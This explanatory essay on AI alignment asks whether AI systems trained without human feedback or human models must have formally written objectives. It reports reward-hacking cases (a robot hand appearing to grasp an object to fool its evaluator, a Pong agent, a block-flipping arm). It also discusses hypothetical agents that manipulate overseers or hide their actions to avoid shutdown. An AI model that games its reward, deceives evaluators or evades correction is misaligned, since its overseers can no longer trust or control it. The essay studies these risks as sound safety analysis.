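# Formal objectives for AI systems that do not learn from human feedback

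## Learning goals from people, and the proposal to do without it

Developers can give an AI system a goal by writing it as a formula or program, or by having the system learn it from people's ratings, choices and demonstrations. The chatbots of 2026 rely on the second method for at least part of their training. A few safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI that never learns about people at all, because a system ignorant of people could not easily deceive or manipulate them. Such a system could not learn its goal from human ratings, which seems to leave only formal objectives, meaning goals written so exactly that a computer can score the system's results without asking anyone. Written goals introduce errors of their own, so the case for the proposal depends on whether those errors are a worse risk than deception and manipulation.

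### Written goals and learned goals

Much of the debate concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and adjusts itself to get more reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Most tasks have no score, so a programmer has to write a rule that computes the reward from the system's sensor readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. According to the paper, a simple rule will capture roughly what the programmer had in mind, but the robot will often satisfy the rule without satisfying the programmer.

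OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the two methods on a single task, a backflip by a simulated robot. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for it. In simplified notation it reads:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backward roll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{joint drive} + 0.05\,\text{backward slide})$$

Joint drive here means the motor commands multiplied by readings from the robot's body. A robot trained on this formula did flip, but the researchers thought its flip was "a lot less elegant" than that of a robot trained without a formula. To train the second robot, a person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of short clips and picking the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip.

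Both goals came from people, in the sense that a person wrote one and a person judged the other, but the two training processes contained different information. The formula's only information about its author is the four or five quantities the author chose to include. The other robot learned from a running prediction of what one particular person would choose.

Preference learning means deriving a system's goal from human behaviour, and comparisons are one form of it. If a person can perform the task, a system can copy what they do or infer the reward that would explain it. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons for tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well, such as controlling a body with many joints and a very non-human shape.

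### How a reward model works

The process begins with people comparing outputs. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were clips one to two seconds long, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not tell, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

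Next, a neural network learns to predict the comparisons. This network is the reward model. It assigns each output a score, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt $x$, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes it as

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

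Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the clip the person picked, so it is about 0.13 if that probability was 88% and about 2.1 if it was 12%. In the 2017 version, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, since people make some errors even when the right choice is obvious.

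The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons, so the scores have no natural zero and don't measure whether the better of two answers is any good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

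Finally, a second system learns to score well on the reward model. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. The method is designed so that people don't need to review most of these outputs. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the same experiments, reports that people reviewed only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and the method did not work at all on a couple of them.

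In these experiments the three steps ran at the same time. When the researchers instead stopped the human feedback early, the agent kept exploring, and the reward model had to extrapolate to situations that no one had judged. In Pong, the agent learned to bat the ball back and forth indefinitely because the reward model overrated this behavior. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

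The same method later made chatbots possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its standard form to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. A language model first learns from examples to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Developers then train a reward model, usually starting from that same language model, on people's choices between answers. Finally, they train the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing it too hard makes the model worse. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, but the goal still comes from human choices.

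### Human models, and what people want

The proposal to avoid learning about people covers much more than reward models. In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "human models" for two things. One is any learned model of what people value, based on what they say, do or approve of. The other is any learned model that predicts or imitates human thought or behaviour, even if capturing preferences was not the aim of training. A network that has learned to continue arguments on internet forums therefore contains human models even before anyone collects preference comparisons to train a reward model.

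Kumar and Garrabrant also distinguish people's actual preferences from the procedures people use to evaluate them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, which they may not fully know themselves. The procedures include approval, or judging what looks good with limited time and information. Human models capture these procedures, so even a perfectly accurate model of whether people would say yes to a proposal models their approval rather than their actual preferences.

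In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that to the person watching the video it appeared to be grasping it. The person wanted a grasp but evaluated the robot by glancing at a flat image, so the evaluation rewarded behavior the person did not want. The researchers fixed the procedure by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. Probably nothing in the robot's controller represented the evaluator; trial and error found a pose that earned a high score. The human model in this case was the reward model, which had learned only which clip a person would pick.

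### From the behaviorist genie to STEM AI

About a decade ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI that knows a great deal about matter but very little about minds. He called it a "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. In this literature, a genie is an AI that carries out a series of limited orders rather than pursuing long-term aims by itself. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines the behaviorist kind as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members declined to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. Yudkowsky argued that such a system might still invent technology important enough to change the world's situation.

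Arbital lists the dangers that the restriction might reduce. An AI with detailed models of minds could manipulate its programmers. It could simulate people so fully that the simulations themselves might suffer. It could also find it easier to redesign itself, or start reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. According to the page, the builders would need a reliable way to tell every time the AI was modelling a human or anything humans have partly affected, which includes a great deal on Earth. Most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain.

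Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, wrote in a comment on the page that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction solved much. He thought that if an AI is nearly under control but becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up in some other way.

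Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at greater length about genies in general in the comments to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano held that an AI cannot really carry out instructions unless it can predict its user well. For example, an order to do no harm seems to require predicting what the user would count as harm. Yudkowsky replied that it is plausibly far easier to build a cautious AI that makes a burrito with few side effects, and reports any large effects it expects, than to build one that can predict what people would think about AI burrito-making and its long-term impact on society.

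Christiano then imagined a genie that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of the reply. He claimed that it should fail catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the original genie would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015), in the comment *My weak claim is that the*, accepted this "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, if the machine had only simulated asking the previous 99 questions, people who had never seen them might answer the next one differently. The two did not resolve their main disagreement, which was whether the safe part of a task can be specified without a good model of the person who sets it.

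In 2019, Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind and a MIRI associate, and Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, returned to the idea and asked for concrete approaches that people could try. They observed that nearly all engineering work on AI safety assumed human models from the start, while the work that did without them was mostly theory. They also thought designers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done either very well or not at all. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video.

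Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gave the idea its most definite form and called it STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from science, engineering or mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a neural network represents internally, to confirm that the model considers nothing outside those problems. Inspection matters because restricting the training data may not keep out all information about people. As Kumar and Garrabrant had pointed out, even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them, and a problem such as planning a city's transport is hard to state without describing the people who will use it.

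The main motive for all these versions is fear of manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can predict their mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and their reactions to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model against them, so an ordinary programming error might be enough to turn the first into the second. They added that human approval is better evidence of quality when the system has not been fitted to human approval. Hubinger argued that a system without complex models of human behaviour could not trick people "to nearly the same extent". These arguments rest on plausibility, and neither text includes an experiment. The robot hand is a reason for some caution about them, since it fooled its evaluator with next to no psychology. But the score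 that shaped its behaviour came from a human's judgement, which the proposal would remove.

### Where things stand in 2026

The leading general-purpose systems do learn from people. Lambert describes their training as a large first stage of predicting text, primarily from the web, followed by a range of other methods. Learning from human comparisons is now only one of these. Another, which has grown quickly since late 2024, rewards a model when a program can verify its answer, as in mathematics. Although this reward comes from a program, the training still starts with a model of human writing. DeepSeek R1, the system that made this kind of training famous, used 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, against 2.8 million hours for pretraining its underlying language model. The share spent on later training has risen since then, but nothing in that training requires the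 model to lose what it learned from human writing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also raises the concern that models which learn to predict text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, in ways that nobody intended or controls.

The existing systems closest to AI without human models are narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025) and *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describe two models from the research group Polymathic AI: Walrus, which predicts the motion of fluids, and AION-1, which works on astronomical data. Both have little opportunity to learn about people, but they are also far from the broad scientific problem-solver that Hubinger had in mind. Ho (2026), a senior research scientist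 at the Flatiron Institute, writes that there is still no generalist AI model able to move across the sciences.

These narrow systems have the advantage of ready-made goals. The rules of chess define a win, and a fluid simulation determines whether a prediction about the fluid was right. Designing a safe drug or a good transport system comes with no such goal. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that they did not know where a system would get one if it could not learn from people what they want. Someone would have to turn useful tasks into exact ones that make no reference to people, and humans would have to do this either unaided or with help from machines that also do not model humans.

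## Does giving up human feedback force goals to be written formally?

Kumar and Garrabrant expected that someone would have to turn useful tasks into exact ones before a system without human models could work on them. Four premises lie behind that expectation, the last of which draws on the other three:

1. A system that learns by training, or that searches through possible answers, needs a criterion for ranking its outputs.
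2. If no human judgement or behaviour supplies the criterion, a procedure has to compute it.
3. A system without a human model cannot fill in what the author of the criterion left unsaid.
4. So the criterion has to be exact, and it has to cover everything the system can affect.

The need for a criterion is hard to dispute. A pocket calculator needs none because a programmer wrote out every step it takes. But nobody can write out the steps for inventing a drug, so developers train a system or have it search among candidates. Both methods require some way to tell better candidates from worse ones, which a program must provide if people don't.

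A robot arm described by Google DeepMind (2020) shows what happens to the things an author leaves unsaid. Its designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on top of another. The arm flipped the red block over and collected the reward. A person with the same instruction would have guessed what it was for, but the arm's controller had nothing to guess with. In general, suppose the numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ describe everything people care about in an outcome, and the criterion $C$ uses only the first $k$ of them. Then

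$$C(s_1,\dots,s_k,\;s_{k+1},\dots,s_n) = C(s_1,\dots,s_k,\;s'_{k+1},\dots,s'_n)$$

whatever values the remaining quantities take. A system that has only $C$ to go on will rate a disaster in those quantities as no worse than a success.

The objective must therefore be complete, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty. The rules of chess cover everything a chess program can affect, but a system that runs a laboratory can affect the staff, the drains and the people who live downstream, so its objective has to account for them too.

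Several kinds of system seem to be counterexamples to the argument. A real counterexample would have to avoid both a formal objective and human models.

### Measured data as the target

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, learned mostly from shapes that laboratories had measured, so no one had to write a definition of a correctly folded protein. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used it as his example of superhuman science without human feedback in a debate with Garrabrant. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of that debate.

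AlphaFold still has a formal objective. Its training compares predicted protein shapes with measured ones, so the objective consists of an error formula and a very large table of measurements, and a computer can calculate the score without asking anyone. Its developers had to write only the formula, since experiments supplied the measurements. The table contains little that could help a system model humans, beyond some evidence of which proteins people thought worth measuring.

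The same arrangement gives the opposite result when the table consists of human writing. A language model that learns to predict text also has an exactly computed error and no raters, but it learns models of humans from that writing. The premise about computed criteria therefore has to exclude human behaviour as well as human judgement.

Measurements can settle factual questions, such as whether a predicted protein shape was wrong, but not whether a drug that binds to the protein is worth its side effects. Records of past drugs would help with that only if they included how patients fared and what patients thought of their outcomes, which would make the data partly about people again.

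Garrabrant hoped that some engineering tasks could be stated as exact problems. He thought he might be able to turn questions about building a quantum computer into mathematical ones, or to specify a task inside a physics simulation about as precisely as the rules specify Go. He admitted that he did not know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner. Someone in the audience suggested that the tasks such methods can handle in practice are those that a computer with unlimited power could solve by brute force. Go meets this condition, because a computer could in principle try every game. Brute force works only if the program can recognise a right answer, so meeting the condition amounts to having a formal objective.

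### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose moving beyond human ratings and argue that AI systems will become superhuman by learning mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a superintelligence that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion.

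Silver and Sutton object to ratings because the rater usually judges an action before anyone has seen its effects. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that raters underestimate. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could be rewarded based on exam results, and a system looking for stronger materials could be rewarded based on strength measurements from a simulator. They also point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of which people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

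If a programmer fixes the signals and how to combine them, the result is a formal objective. An AI with such an objective can do without human raters and still contain many models of people. A tutor rewarded for exam results, for example, has good reason to learn when its student gets bored and what kind of praise keeps the student working. Silver and Sutton intend their agents to learn from users who report whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts, and a health assistant would predict its future conversations with the user as well as the user's heart rate. They compare this to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience.

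A single fixed reward signal would suit a general assistant poorly, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose the reward. The user might type "improve my fitness", and the network would return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the network according to the user's satisfaction. They describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals as the lower-level goal. A small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning. In their example, if the system were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

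With this addition, the programmer no longer has to write the whole goal. But a network that turns "fitness" into a combination of measurements must reflect what people mean by fitness, and adjusting it to satisfy the user is preference learning.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. Byrnes works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations. In his reading of the two-level scheme, the reward might be a weighted sum of a hundred measurements,

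$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100}$$

where a smaller learning system sets the weights $w_i$ according to whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that every choice of weights gives a dangerous goal. If the reward depends on the steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever method of moving around in it doesn't help if every spot has snakes.

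Byrnes argues that making the user's feedback the only reward would not solve the problem either, because the agent could pressure or alter the user to get better feedback. He accepts that developers can correct bad rewards as they go with today's agents, but says this stops working once an agent can plan ways around their corrections, for example by hiding what it is doing until they can no longer switch it off.

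Byrnes has no experiment with an agent of that kind, and he gives only examples to support his claim that every weighting is dangerous. Silver and Sutton give no worked-out reward function that anyone could test. Byrnes has the stronger argument on whether learning removes the need for exactness. He notes that "the reward function is written in source code, not in natural language". The source code can contain a second learning system, but then someone has to specify what that system learns from and what counts as success for it. In his example, the programmer doesn't have to spell out fitness but does have to write exact code that registers a button press. Ordinary preference learning also has exact parts of this kind.

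Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because he regards the brain as a reinforcement learning system with its own reward function, and some people are both very capable and kind. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that human social drives depend partly on something like inspecting the brain's thoughts, and not only on outward behaviour. If someone wrote such a reward as a program, it would be a formal objective for an agent that understood people very well. So an AI with a formal objective can still model humans, even if any AI that doesn't model humans needs a formal objective.

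### People who score only results

If developers keep human scorers but show them only the finished answer, nobody has to write a formal objective, because the scorers can recognise a good result without defining one. How much the system learns about the scorers depends on the task. If it solves physics problems and people mark the solutions right or wrong, it learns mostly about physics and little about the people marking. If it writes advertisements, it has to learn about people, because a good result depends on how they react.

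In Bensinger's transcript, Shah rated AI systems from 0 to 10 by how much they model humans, and argued that a system's rating depends mostly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. On this view, people could help train an AI to do physics without teaching it much about themselves. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever the training method.

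Garrabrant answered that people who oversee an AI usually judge how it reasons as well as what it concludes, which gives it much more information about them. Shah agreed, and said he had started with a stronger claim because he had not appreciated this. He guessed that judging the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but might add only about 1% in sales or marketing. His claim about tasks still holds when people score only results, but it is a judgement, since neither of them had measured how much any system learned about its scorers.

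Hiding the reasoning does not guarantee that the scores are free of human quirks. The people who rewarded OpenAI's robot hand for appearing to grasp an object were judging a result, but from a flat image. A scorer who decides whether a design looks sensible passes on a good deal about human perception. Reading a voltmeter passes on very little, but a program can do that too. Human scorers are most useful where no instrument will do, and in many of those cases the score depends on their impressions. In some cases it depends on them much less. A mathematician can check an informal proof that no program can parse, and whether the proof is valid has little to do with the mathematician's tastes.

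### Clues in the world, and rules in plain words

Another way to avoid writing a goal is to infer it from how people have already arranged things. *Thoughts on Human Models* mentions work by Shah and colleagues in 2019 on using the information about human preferences that is latent in the world. As an illustration, take a worn path across a lawn that bends around a flower bed. Nobody wrote a rule about the flowers or rated anyone's walking, but the bend suggests that people wanted to spare them. Bayes' rule gives the form of the inference:

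$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{state}) \propto P(\text{state} \mid \text{preference}) \times P(\text{preference})$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the world would look like this if people had that preference. To estimate it, a system needs a human model, meaning some account of how people with a given preference behave. The model might be crude, assuming only that people walk where they like while doing as little harm as possible to what they value. A crude model would be much less useful for manipulating people than a detailed psychological one.

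Shah thought this kind of evidence was more promising than a general penalty for having large effects on the world. It can help distinguish good effects from bad ones, and the AI weighs it instead of treating it as final. Those advantages come from interpreting the world as something people have shaped for their own reasons, so only a system that models people to some extent can have them.

Rules in ordinary language raise a similar difficulty. A developer could write "design a cheap transport system that harms no one" and have a language model score the designs. The developer doesn't have to define harm, because the language model interprets the word using what it has learned about people. The goal can be informal only because the language model serves as a model of humans.

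The language model could judge the work of a more powerful system, the designer, that knows nothing about people. But training the designer on the judge's scores would give it thousands of hints about what the judge accepts, much as a reward model does. Developers could instead use the language model only once, before training, to turn the plain-language rule into an exact one. People could then check and freeze the exact rule, and the designer would never interact with the language model. This seems to be the best use of plain language for someone who wants an ignorant designer, and it ends with a formal objective. It still falls short of what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, because the language model that translates the rule models humans. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that it is hard to see how anyone could automate the work without such a machine.

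### Ignorance about people comes in degrees

The premise that a system without a human model cannot fill in what its author left unsaid treats human models as something a system either has or lacks. Yudkowsky's ranking of systems by how well they can work out what a user means suggests a more gradual picture. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* has six levels, starting from none:

| Level | What the system knows about people, and how it uses this |
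|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Nothing. People must check each possible side effect of its plans. |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Some human goals, and which parts of the world matter to people. It proposes fewer plans that people would reject. |
| Do What You Know I Understood | What people believe. It reports where it expects a different outcome from the one they expect. |
| Do What I Know I Mean | A psychological model that predicts behaviour. It can work out why someone gave an order. |
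| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | How further knowledge might change a person's mind. It should normally warn the person, not act on the guess. |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would ask for if they were as smart as the system. It does that. |

Arbital's example is an order to cure a patient's cancer. A system at the lowest level might propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, and someone would have to veto it. A system one level up knows that effects on human health are significant and that users generally prefer good health to bad, so it plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts. Two levels above that, a system can read a large collection of online writing and guess that the user gave the order out of concern for the patient.

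The second level matters most here. Much of what a surgeon needs to know about a patient's interests is that blood should stay inside the body and organs should keep working. A system given a list of such facts would fill some gaps in its instructions even if it had no way to predict what a person would say or believe. The premise therefore holds strictly only for systems at the lowest level. Above that, the more a system knows about people, the more gaps it can fill and the less of its instructions needs to be exact.

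But what the system learns about preferences fills the gaps only if something in its goal makes it act on those preferences. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers kill others by using their understanding of what those others want.

Moving up the levels also brings back the danger of manipulation, and Arbital lists further risks. A system that invents plans from its own idea of what people mean has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. This may matter less if the system uses its understanding only to flag doubtful plans from elsewhere. Users may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Arbital's example is a method that works 99% of the time when it needs to work 99.999999% of the time, or fail only once in a hundred million tries.

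### How much a goal has to contain

Shah doubted that systems near the bottom of such a scale could do enough to be worth building. In a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, he put the point in terms of bits of information. An AI could behave in a huge number of ways, and each bit about what people want rules out half of them. If there were $N$ possible behaviours to begin with, then $b$ bits leave

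$$\frac{N}{2^b}$$

Ten bits of information narrow a million possible behaviours to about a thousand, and twenty bits narrow them to roughly one. An instruction to prefer plans with small side effects, other things being equal, provides only a few bits. Shah worried that a version of this rule strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce a system that never did anything.

He argued that the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. A system that does this well understands people, so it has a human model. Excluding human models therefore limits how much information a system can get and how useful it can be. He compared a phone assistant that probably ran on rules with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. He allowed that tools with formal specifications might be useful without human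 models, but expected their usefulness to be limited too.

The argument about bits does not apply equally to every task. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet a system that pursues a win under those rules can find play that no human would have thought of. The person who wrote the goal supplied only the few bits that define winning, and the system found the rest by searching. A short goal can therefore single out very specific behaviour when the task has an exact definition of success, as proving a stated theorem does. Planning a city's transport has no such definition, and the argument is stronger the more the work people want from AI resembles transport planning.

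Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They observe that explicit specifications are fragile because they usually leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers turned to having machines work out the goal. They also doubt that the exact tasks would be enough, since giving people access to a system that could prove any theorem, or build objects atom by atom, would not obviously lead to a future they would want. For some tasks, they add, modelling people may be the best way to perform well, because the abilities developers want to copy from people may be hard to separate from information about what people prefer.

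Their concern about implicit human models makes the demand for completeness even harder to meet. A goal that covered everything a transport system affects would have to include how much passengers dislike waiting in the rain, what they will pay to save ten minutes, how much noise they tolerate at night, and much else. A capable system could learn enough from such a document to form models of people, so the builders of a system with wide effects cannot give it a complete goal and also keep it ignorant of humans.

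### The version that survives

The argument that goals must be formal holds for a system that has no human model and is trained without human scores, because its builders must give it a criterion that a program can compute. They need not write out all of the goal's content, since measurements can supply some of it, as they did for AlphaFold. If they allow a little human modelling, the goal need not be quite so formal. They can have people score only the results of tasks that have little to do with people, or give the system a list of things people care about.

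No one could write a goal that covers everything a system can affect if it acts freely in the world, so the workable version of the proposal limits what the system can affect. A program that just returns proofs or molecular structures needs a goal that covers only those. The people who decide what to do with the output then have to think about the patient and the neighbours.

That decision brings back human judgement after the system has done its work. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that if people reject a flawed design and then repair the system that produced it, they select over time for systems whose flaws people don't notice. They considered this pressure much weaker than training directly on human approval, because it acts less often and from outside the training process. The pressure grows with the number of rejections, so it is weaker when the formal objective is nearly right at the start.

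## What a formal objective is, with a worked example

A formal objective can be one line of algebra or a hundred pages of rules, as long as a program can apply it without human input. The form matters because some forms cannot express certain goals, and some give a system a task it can never finish.

### The main forms

In reinforcement learning the usual form is a reward function, a formula that turns each step into a number. The Farama Foundation, which maintains practice problems for the field, uses this one for the task of swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there:

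$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,u^2)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle away from upright, $\dot\theta$ is the speed of rotation and $u$ is the force of the motor. The reward is zero, its maximum, when the pendulum is upright and motionless with the motor off. The lowest possible reward for a single step is about −16.3. The weights reflect a judgement that leaning over is much worse than using the motor. A cost function works the same way with the sign reversed, so the system tries to make it small.

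A standard reward function depends only on the latest step. Suppose a robot must check a valve at some point before it starts a pump. The reward for starting the pump cannot depend on whether the robot checked the valve, unless the description of the current situation includes that fact.

Temporal logic can express rules about a whole sequence of events. It adds a few symbols to ordinary logic, including $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually", so "never a collision" becomes $G(\neg \text{collision})$. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of robots and similar agents controlled by large AI models, uses rules of this kind for hazards such as liquids near electronics. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives an example for an agent that moves around a grid:

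$$G(\neg \text{bomb}) \wedge F(\text{goal})$$

The agent must never enter a cell with a bomb and must eventually reach the goal. Without the second requirement, an agent that never moves would satisfy the objective.

Such a formula is either true or false of a given run, so it cannot by itself rank a quick arrival above a slow one. Someone also has to define its terms. *SENTINEL* uses a simulator to determine which facts hold at each moment, and limits its rules to facts that current simulators can provide. In a real kitchen, a programmer would have to write a test for whether a glass of water is "near" a laptop.

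Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 forms of objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that five of these forms, including temporal logic, can each express some task that the other four cannot. They suspect that the most expressive forms are too hard to optimise in practice.

In mathematics, the objective can be a statement to prove, such as the claim that there is always a larger prime:

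$$\forall n\;\exists p\;(p > n \;\text{and}\; p \text{ is prime})$$

A proof checker accepts a proof if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. People then need to understand only those lines, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

Programmers usually rely on a test suite, a list of inputs and their required outputs. Two tests for a sorting program might be `sort([3,1,2]) = [1,2,3]` and `sort([]) = []`. A program that only stored these two answers would pass both tests without being able to sort any other list. A stronger requirement covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from one language to another, where the new program must be equivalent to the old one. A system generally needs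 a proof to establish this equivalence for every input.

When an output matters mainly for its effects, a simulator can estimate those effects and a formula can score them. *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design* (Holliday, 2025) scores bus networks by how long simulated passengers would take to reach their destinations. The calculation assumes that every passenger takes the fastest route available. This assumption is crude, but Holliday wrote it by hand, so the planning program did not have to learn it from anyone's behaviour.

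### Scores to maximise and requirements to meet

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. This takes a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. They rule out specifications that score the state of the world without an upper limit, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A driver told not to hit anything can comply completely, unlike a company told to earn as much as possible. A system that is maximising a score always has a reason to look for stranger ways to raise it, and strange solutions are the ones most likely to score well without being what the score's author wanted. Once a system has fully met a requirement, it gains nothing by searching further.

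An upper limit alone does not achieve this. The pendulum's reward cannot exceed zero, but a pendulum that starts hanging down must lose some reward as it swings up. A learner that doesn't know the best achievable total will keep trying to reduce that loss. The probability of avoiding a collision cannot exceed one, but a driving system can always try to raise it from 99.9% to 99.99%, perhaps by staying parked.

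The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore includes a pass mark. The specification $\psi$ gives each way of behaving, $\pi$, a value between 0 and 1 relative to a world model $m$, and the system passes if the value lies in a permissible set. With a pass mark of 0.999, for example, the condition would be

$$\psi(\pi, m) \ge 0.999$$

and a system would gain nothing by going from 0.999 to 0.9999.

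This relieves the pressure only if the developers also state the rest of the system's goal as something that can be finished, such as finding a design that costs less than a given amount. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the AI that the verifier checks. If that AI maximises profit within the safety rules, its objective gives it no reason to be safer than the rules require, and still rewards anything profitable that the developers forgot to forbid.

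### Which specifications do without human models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a safety specification from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Their scale is not about human models, but it is possible to work out which levels are compatible with avoiding them:

| Level | Source of the specification | Can the system do without human models? |
|---|---|---|
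| 0 | There is no specification. | Yes, but it has no safety requirement to meet. |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by their intuitions and preferences. | Not if it trains on their judgements. |
| 2 | People write a rule in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets it. | No. The interpreter is a human model. |
| 3 | People write exact rules for limited properties. | Yes. |
| 4 | The rule is in formal logic, but neural networks recognise some of the human concepts in it. | It depends on the concept. |
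| 5 | An AI writes the rule in parts, and people audit every part. | Only if the AI that writes the rule can too. |
| 6 | People write exact rules for comprehensive properties. | In principle, though the rules describe people. |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts. | No. |

The proposal is easiest to defend at Level 3. Collision avoidance for robots belongs at this level, and so, it seems, do two other examples from the paper: a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. According to the paper, engineers who design automatic controllers already write specifications routinely.

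At level 4, a network trained on thousands of human verdicts to recognise harm is a human model, because it has learned what people consider harmful, while a network that recognises a wet floor from a moisture sensor learns nothing about people. Level 5 has the same drawback as using a language model to turn plain-language rules into exact ones, because in both cases the drafter models humans. A system able to use a level 7 specification would have the most complete human model possible.

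That leaves level 3, and level 6 to the extent that people can write it. Level 6 is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. They suggest making the work easier by specifying the whole system instead of each component. For example, people can write an exact rule about what a car may hit without defining what it means for its camera software to label every object correctly.

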